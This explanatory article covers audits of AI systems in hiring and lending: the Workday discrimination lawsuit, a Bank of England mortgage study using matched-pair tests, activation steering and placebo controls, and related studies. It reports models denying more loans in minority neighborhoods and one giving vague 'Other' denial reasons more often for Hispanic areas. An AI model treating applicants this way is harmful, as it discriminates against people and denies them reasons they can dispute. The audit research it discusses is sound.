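The court in the main American lawsuit over such tools has not yet decided whether they discriminate. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its platform rejected him more than 100 times. The court let him pursue a disparate-impact claim but rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as proxies for disability. The plaintiffs asked in September to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the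 age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have revealed his race. The college experiment suggests that a model can respond to such a clue, but the models it tested favored Morehouse and were not Workday's. Workday says that its tools consider only qualifications and that employers make the decisions. But human decision-makers may not be much of a safeguard. In an experiment with 528 people that Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite, participants followed a biased model's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

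The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data for either kind of audit. According to Strydom (2026) in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because the employers own them and Workday can't freely access them. The court also let Workday withhold its own bias tests of one tool, because its lawyers had used the results to give legal advice. Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it.

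Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence about the software's effect. The plaintiffs cite 356 million applications and 27 million job offers on Workday's platform in 2024, so about 8% of applications led to an offer. If a tool cut an applicant's chance of an offer from 8% to 4%, rejection would be the usual result with or without the tool.

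A matched-pair test would not need the applicants' records, but someone would have to run it on Workday's actual tools. More than 11,500 organizations use the company's software, and each chooses which features to turn on and how to configure them. The court has also ruled that Workday is not responsible for screening by criteria an employer chose. The tester would therefore have to keep those criteria fixed and show that the gap came from Workday's own AI.

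## A language model that decides on mortgages

In the résumé audits, matched-pair tests found gaps between groups, and researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports a mortgage model that showed no gap in a matched-pair test, although its activations still differed between applicants with Black-associated and white-associated names. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that equal decisions can hide a bias. Their study is a preliminary draft, and although both work at the Bank of England, the views are their own.

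The experiments mainly used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model with 12 billion parameters that Google trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful stereotypes. Lenders don't usually let a language model approve loans by itself, because older statistical models predict default better from tables of data. But a lender might combine the two, using the language model to extract information from documents.

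### Equal approvals

Tripathy and Buckmann made up 1,500 mortgage applications and submitted each one under two names, one Black-associated and one white-associated. The credit score, income, county, loan amount and ratio of the loan to the property's value were the same in both versions. The software allowed the model only two answers, A to approve or B to deny. The model gives each letter a score, and the score for A minus the score for B is its *margin*. A positive margin means approval, and a large positive margin means the model strongly favored approval.

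The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed within only 22 of the 1,500 pairs. It approved just the white-associated name in 12 of these and just the Black-associated name in 10, a split that chance alone could easily produce (*p* = 0.83). The test was also fairly precise, which matters because a small test can get a high *p*-value by missing a real gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about half a percentage point in favor of Black-associated names to three quarters of a point in favor of white-associated ones.

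The researchers also ran a regression that controlled for credit score and the other details. Matched pairs don't need these controls, but the regression also estimated a gap for each of 20 credit-score bands, which could reveal opposite gaps that cancel out in the total. It showed no significant gap in approvals or margins, although with about 75 pairs per band it could have missed a modest one.

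A model that ignored the applications would pass these tests too. For example, the version of Gemma without instruction training approved everyone. The trained version approved applicants with higher credit scores more often, so it was responding to the applicants' finances.

### A difference inside the model

For the internal audit, Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, where the model produces its answer. In each layer, they subtracted the activations for the white-associated name from those for the Black-associated name and averaged the results over all pairs:

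μ = average of (*h*<sub>Black</sub> − *h*<sub>white</sub>).

The length of μ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 near the last, then fell to about 8 in the last layer. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race as it processes the prompt and suppresses it just before answering.

However, the difference was only about 1% of the activations' size both in layer 24, where it began to grow quickly, and in layer 46, where it peaked, so it grew roughly in proportion to the activations between those layers.

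The drop at the end, from 1,200 to 8, may have a similar explanation. Gemma rescales its activations just before it chooses an answer, and the Hugging Face software the researchers used normally reports the last layer after this step. If their figures include the rescaling, much of the drop reflects a change of scale rather than a safeguard against bias.

Any model that can tell two names apart must have some internal difference in how it processes them. An auditor needs to determine whether that difference affects the mortgage decision.

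### Adding the difference while the model runs

To test this, Tripathy and Buckmann used *steering*, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model runs. The résumé study removed a difference between groups, but steering exaggerates it. To push an application toward the Black-associated names, the researchers changed its activations *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + αμ,

and to push it the other way, they subtracted αμ. The number α is the strength, which they varied from 5 to 40.

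Suppose there are only two activations, with values (100, 50), and the average difference is (0.5, −1), about 1% of their size. Steering at a strength of 1 changes them to (100.5, 49), which hardly matters, but a strength of 40 changes them to (120, 10).

The researchers steered 100 of the pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with white-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names.

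| Original decision | Pushed toward | Effect on the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| White-associated name, approved | Black-associated names | Nearly all became denials in layers 18 to 24 at strength 40 |
| Black-associated name, approved | White-associated names | Little change |
| White-associated name, denied | Black-associated names | Little change |
| Black-associated name, denied | White-associated names | Little change |

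Weaker steering changed fewer approvals, and steering the early and late layers had little effect. Tripathy and Buckmann call the effect asymmetric and see it as a bias in one direction that an output audit can't detect.

But a symmetric effect could produce the same pattern. Suppose that pushing an application toward the Black-associated names lowers its margin by 3, and pushing it the other way raises its margin by 3. An approved applicant with a margin of 2 falls to −1 and is denied. A denied applicant with a margin of −5 rises only to −2 and remains denied. The other two combinations in the table push applicants further from the cutoff, so those decisions don't change either. As in the study, only one combination changes any decisions, because the denied applicants started further from the cutoff.

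The researchers could test whether the effect is really one-sided by comparing how far the margin moved in each direction, or by comparing applicants who started equally far from the cutoff. They recorded margins for the output audit but reported the steering results as the share of decisions that changed.

### Results in two other models

Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also treated the two sets of names equally while the internal difference grew through their layers. But in Qwen, steering mainly changed decisions about applicants with Black-associated names, and it worked in later layers. An auditor therefore can't infer from one model which group steering will affect in another.

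In Llama, steering didn't reliably change decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below one half, so the model would usually have written something else. Because the software allows only A or B, it returns a decision even when the model's output no longer makes sense. Tripathy and Buckmann don't take this as proof that Llama is safe from such interventions.

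Steering might also make the model more likely to choose a particular letter without changing how it assesses the applicant. The researchers suspect that the untrained Gemma approved everyone because "A", which stood for approve, is more common than "B" in ordinary text. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested a related form of steering with different answer formats. The standardized effect averaged 4.94 with the original letters but about zero when the letters were reversed. This problem is less likely in the mortgage study, because its steering vector comes from differences between names, not between answers. But strong steering could still favor "B" for reasons unrelated to credit. An auditor could check by repeating the test with "A" for deny and "B" for approve.

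### A placebo with names of the same race

Strong steering in any direction might change the decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore ran a *placebo test*, repeating the steering with differences that should have nothing to do with race. They paired white-associated names with each other and Black-associated names with each other, then calculated the average differences as before. These differences were much smaller, and steering with them changed far fewer approvals.

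This is good evidence that the model consistently represents the two groups of names differently. It is weaker evidence that race changed the decisions, because the placebo vectors were shorter, so the same strength gave a weaker push. They are likely to be short because of how they are constructed. If an activation is 2 units higher for one white-associated name than for another, the difference is +2 or −2 depending on which name comes first, and such differences tend to cancel out in an average.

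The researchers did not report lengthening the placebo vectors to match the vectors they were testing. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that longer vectors had stronger effects when steering a model on multiple-choice questions, and that giving the vectors equal lengths removed much of the difference in effect.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares real steering vectors with three stricter placebos: a vector of the same length, a vector made from the same examples with their labels shuffled, and a vector that disturbs the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real one does. The real vectors shifted behavior in the intended direction by an average of 0.124, while the average for all three placebos was close to zero. The direction in the mortgage study might also pass such a test.

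The mortgage study already includes a test that works like a placebo of equal length. It used the same vector with the sign reversed to push approved applicants with Black-associated names toward the white-associated ones, and few of those approvals became denials. So a strong push does not always lead to denial. But a random direction might show the same pattern if it happened to lower the margin with one sign and raise it with the other.

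To rule this out, an auditor would need to try many random directions of the same length and count how often one turns nearly all approvals into denials. Random directions do have effects at high strengths. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one changed the measured outcome by nearly 8 percentage points at the highest strength. The deliberately chosen directions moved it much more, up by 34 points or down by 25 relative to the random one.

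### Late differences in a middle layer

Steering in Gemma's late layers had little effect, although the difference between the names was largest there. Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether this late difference was just noise by adding the differences from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24, where steering worked. At a strength of only 10, the difference from layer 46 turned every approval for a white-associated name into a denial. The differences from layers 44 and 46 had more effect there than layer 24's own difference. The researchers conclude that the late layers still hold information that can affect the decision, but that the model has learned not to use it there.

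The lengths of the vectors complicate this comparison too. If layer 24's difference had a length of 300 and the late one a length of 1,200, adding the late one at strength 10 would make as large a change as adding the other at strength 40. The experiment does show that the late difference is not pure noise, since noise would be unlikely to change every decision in the same direction. To show that the information had become stronger, the researchers would have to give the two vectors equal lengths.

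It is also unclear whether the model suppresses anything. It may have mostly computed its answer by layer 24, so that no later step uses the information about names. A push at a late layer would then have no effect, even if Google's training had never taught the model to ignore race.

### No feature for race

Tripathy and Buckmann also applied sparse autoencoders, the tool from the occupation study, to four of Gemma's layers. They looked for features that differed between the two sets of names after controlling for the applicants' finances and county. None of the features that differed most had a recognizable connection to race.

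They suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that their dictionaries of about 16,000 features were too small. A third possibility is that the vector does not mainly represent race at the end of the prompt. The names may also suggest social class or age, as they can in résumé audits, and the vector would include those differences. Steering can show that the vector affects decisions without showing what it represents.

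### What can change a decision and what does

The average activations for the two sets of names differ by about 1% of the activations' size, so steering at a strength of 40 changes the activations by about 40%. A strength of 1 moves an application from one group's average to the other's, which is roughly the effect of changing the name on it. In the output audit, changing the name changed the decision in 22 of 1,500 pairs, and these changes did not clearly favor either group.

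A much larger change than the names produce can activate parts of a model that the names never activate. Suppose a unit in a later layer makes denial more likely, but only when its input is above 20. If changing the name moves that input from 0 to 1, the unit never affects a real decision. Steering at a strength of 40 moves the input to 40, which activates the unit and causes the model to deny the loan. The experiment would correctly show that the difference can cause a denial, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model uses the difference to judge applicants.

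*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions, including those that add an average difference, often push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the unnatural part, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, especially one that gives the answer they expected. Whether this matters depends on the claim, since a researcher who only wants to control a model's behavior may not care how the intervention works.

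In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily this happens by building hidden pathways into language models. The pathways had no effect on ordinary test prompts. When they worked by pushing individual units outside their normal range, a method that searches for the most effective intervention relied mainly on them in 81% to 100% of its successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she."

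In unmodified models, however, Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem when they tested the simpler kind of steering that Tripathy and Buckmann used. At most 0.2% of its successes depended on units outside their normal range. But Liu and Chen used strengths of no more than 5, and their check almost always misses unnatural combinations of units that are each within their normal range. Their result gives some reassurance about steering at low strengths but is little evidence about a strength of 40.

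Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) were more careful on this point in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a study of how models rate their confidence in their own answers. They steered Gemma 3 27B at strengths of 2 and 5, and checked that their interventions changed activations by no more than they naturally differ between questions. They also swapped activations between questions, using swaps between two equally confident answers as a placebo. Swaps between a confident answer and an unsure one changed the stated confidence more than the placebo did.

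In some places a probe could detect confidence but steering had no effect, so detecting information did not prove that the model used it. The same was true of race in chest X-rays.

Evidence that a model uses race is stronger when researchers start with unequal outputs and reduce the gap by changing the model's activations, which is called steering. Nguyen and Tan (2025) did this with admissions and hiring decisions in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. Cook and Kazinnik (2025) did it with mortgages in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*. When they stated each applicant's race along with full financial details, five models charged Black applicants between 0.05 and 0.32 percentage points more interest on average. Steering usually reduced the racial differences, by about a third on average across their experiments. This may overstate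 the benefit, because they chose the steering strength that worked best on the same applications they used to measure it. Tripathy and Buckmann's audit of Gemma's outputs found no consistent gap to reduce.

### Is equal treatment enough?

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that the hidden difference is still a risk, because an output audit covers only the model and prompt the auditor tested. If a lender later changes either one, information that has no effect today could start to affect decisions. They found that the equal outputs were fragile. The EU's AI Act calls for measures to prevent bias as well as detect it, and they think regulators should require audits of a model's internals as well as its outputs. A company selling a model would have to show that adding differences for race, sex or age at sensitive layers does not systematically change decisions.

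The opposing view is that discrimination lies in how a lender treats people. A loan officer may notice an applicant's race and know the stereotypes about it, yet judge everyone by the same standard. Cook and Kazinnik define an unbiased model as one that gives identical responses to identical financial inputs, whatever signals of group membership it receives. Their definition does not depend on what happens inside the model.

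Gemma's result is not perfect even by this standard, because the definition applies to each applicant and changing the name altered 22 decisions. Changing one white-associated name to another might alter just as many. An auditor could check by swapping names within the same group and counting the decisions that change.

Removing information about race might not make a model fairer either. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to behave well made them less likely to represent race in ambiguous contexts, and that they showed more bias in word-association tests. A model may need to recognize that a word refers to race to avoid a stereotype. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should remove information about race.

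The dispute depends partly on whether the internal audit predicts future discrimination, which nobody has established. If models that respond strongly to steering are also the ones whose outputs most easily stop being equal, a regulator would have good reason to require the test. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest studying this across many models. Until someone does, a model could fail the test because of strong, unnatural steering that no applicant will ever cause.

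### Neighborhoods and reasons for denial

An auditor can also look for hidden bias by testing more outputs. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) audited four open models using real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. They made 8,373 pairs of applications with the same applicant finances but different neighborhoods. One version in each pair described the real neighborhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the other described a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The prompt gave the percentage of minority residents but not the applicant's race.

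Llama-3.1-8B, which had treated names equally in Tripathy and Buckmann's test, denied more applications from minority neighborhoods in all 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where it denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% for the same applicants in white neighborhoods. A model that treats names equally can therefore still discriminate by neighborhood, although the two studies used different prompts and applications, so the choice of signal may not be the only reason their results differ.

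The applications lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood. Agarwal and colleagues also used a different prompt format from the ones the models were trained on, so the gaps might differ in normal use.

Mistral-7B denied the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of a New York application, it cited "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of cases for the Hispanic neighborhood and 7.7% for the white one. An applicant can't fix or dispute "Other", and American lending rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a denial. An audit of approval rates alone would have missed this difference, but the auditor could find it in the model's answers without examining its activations.
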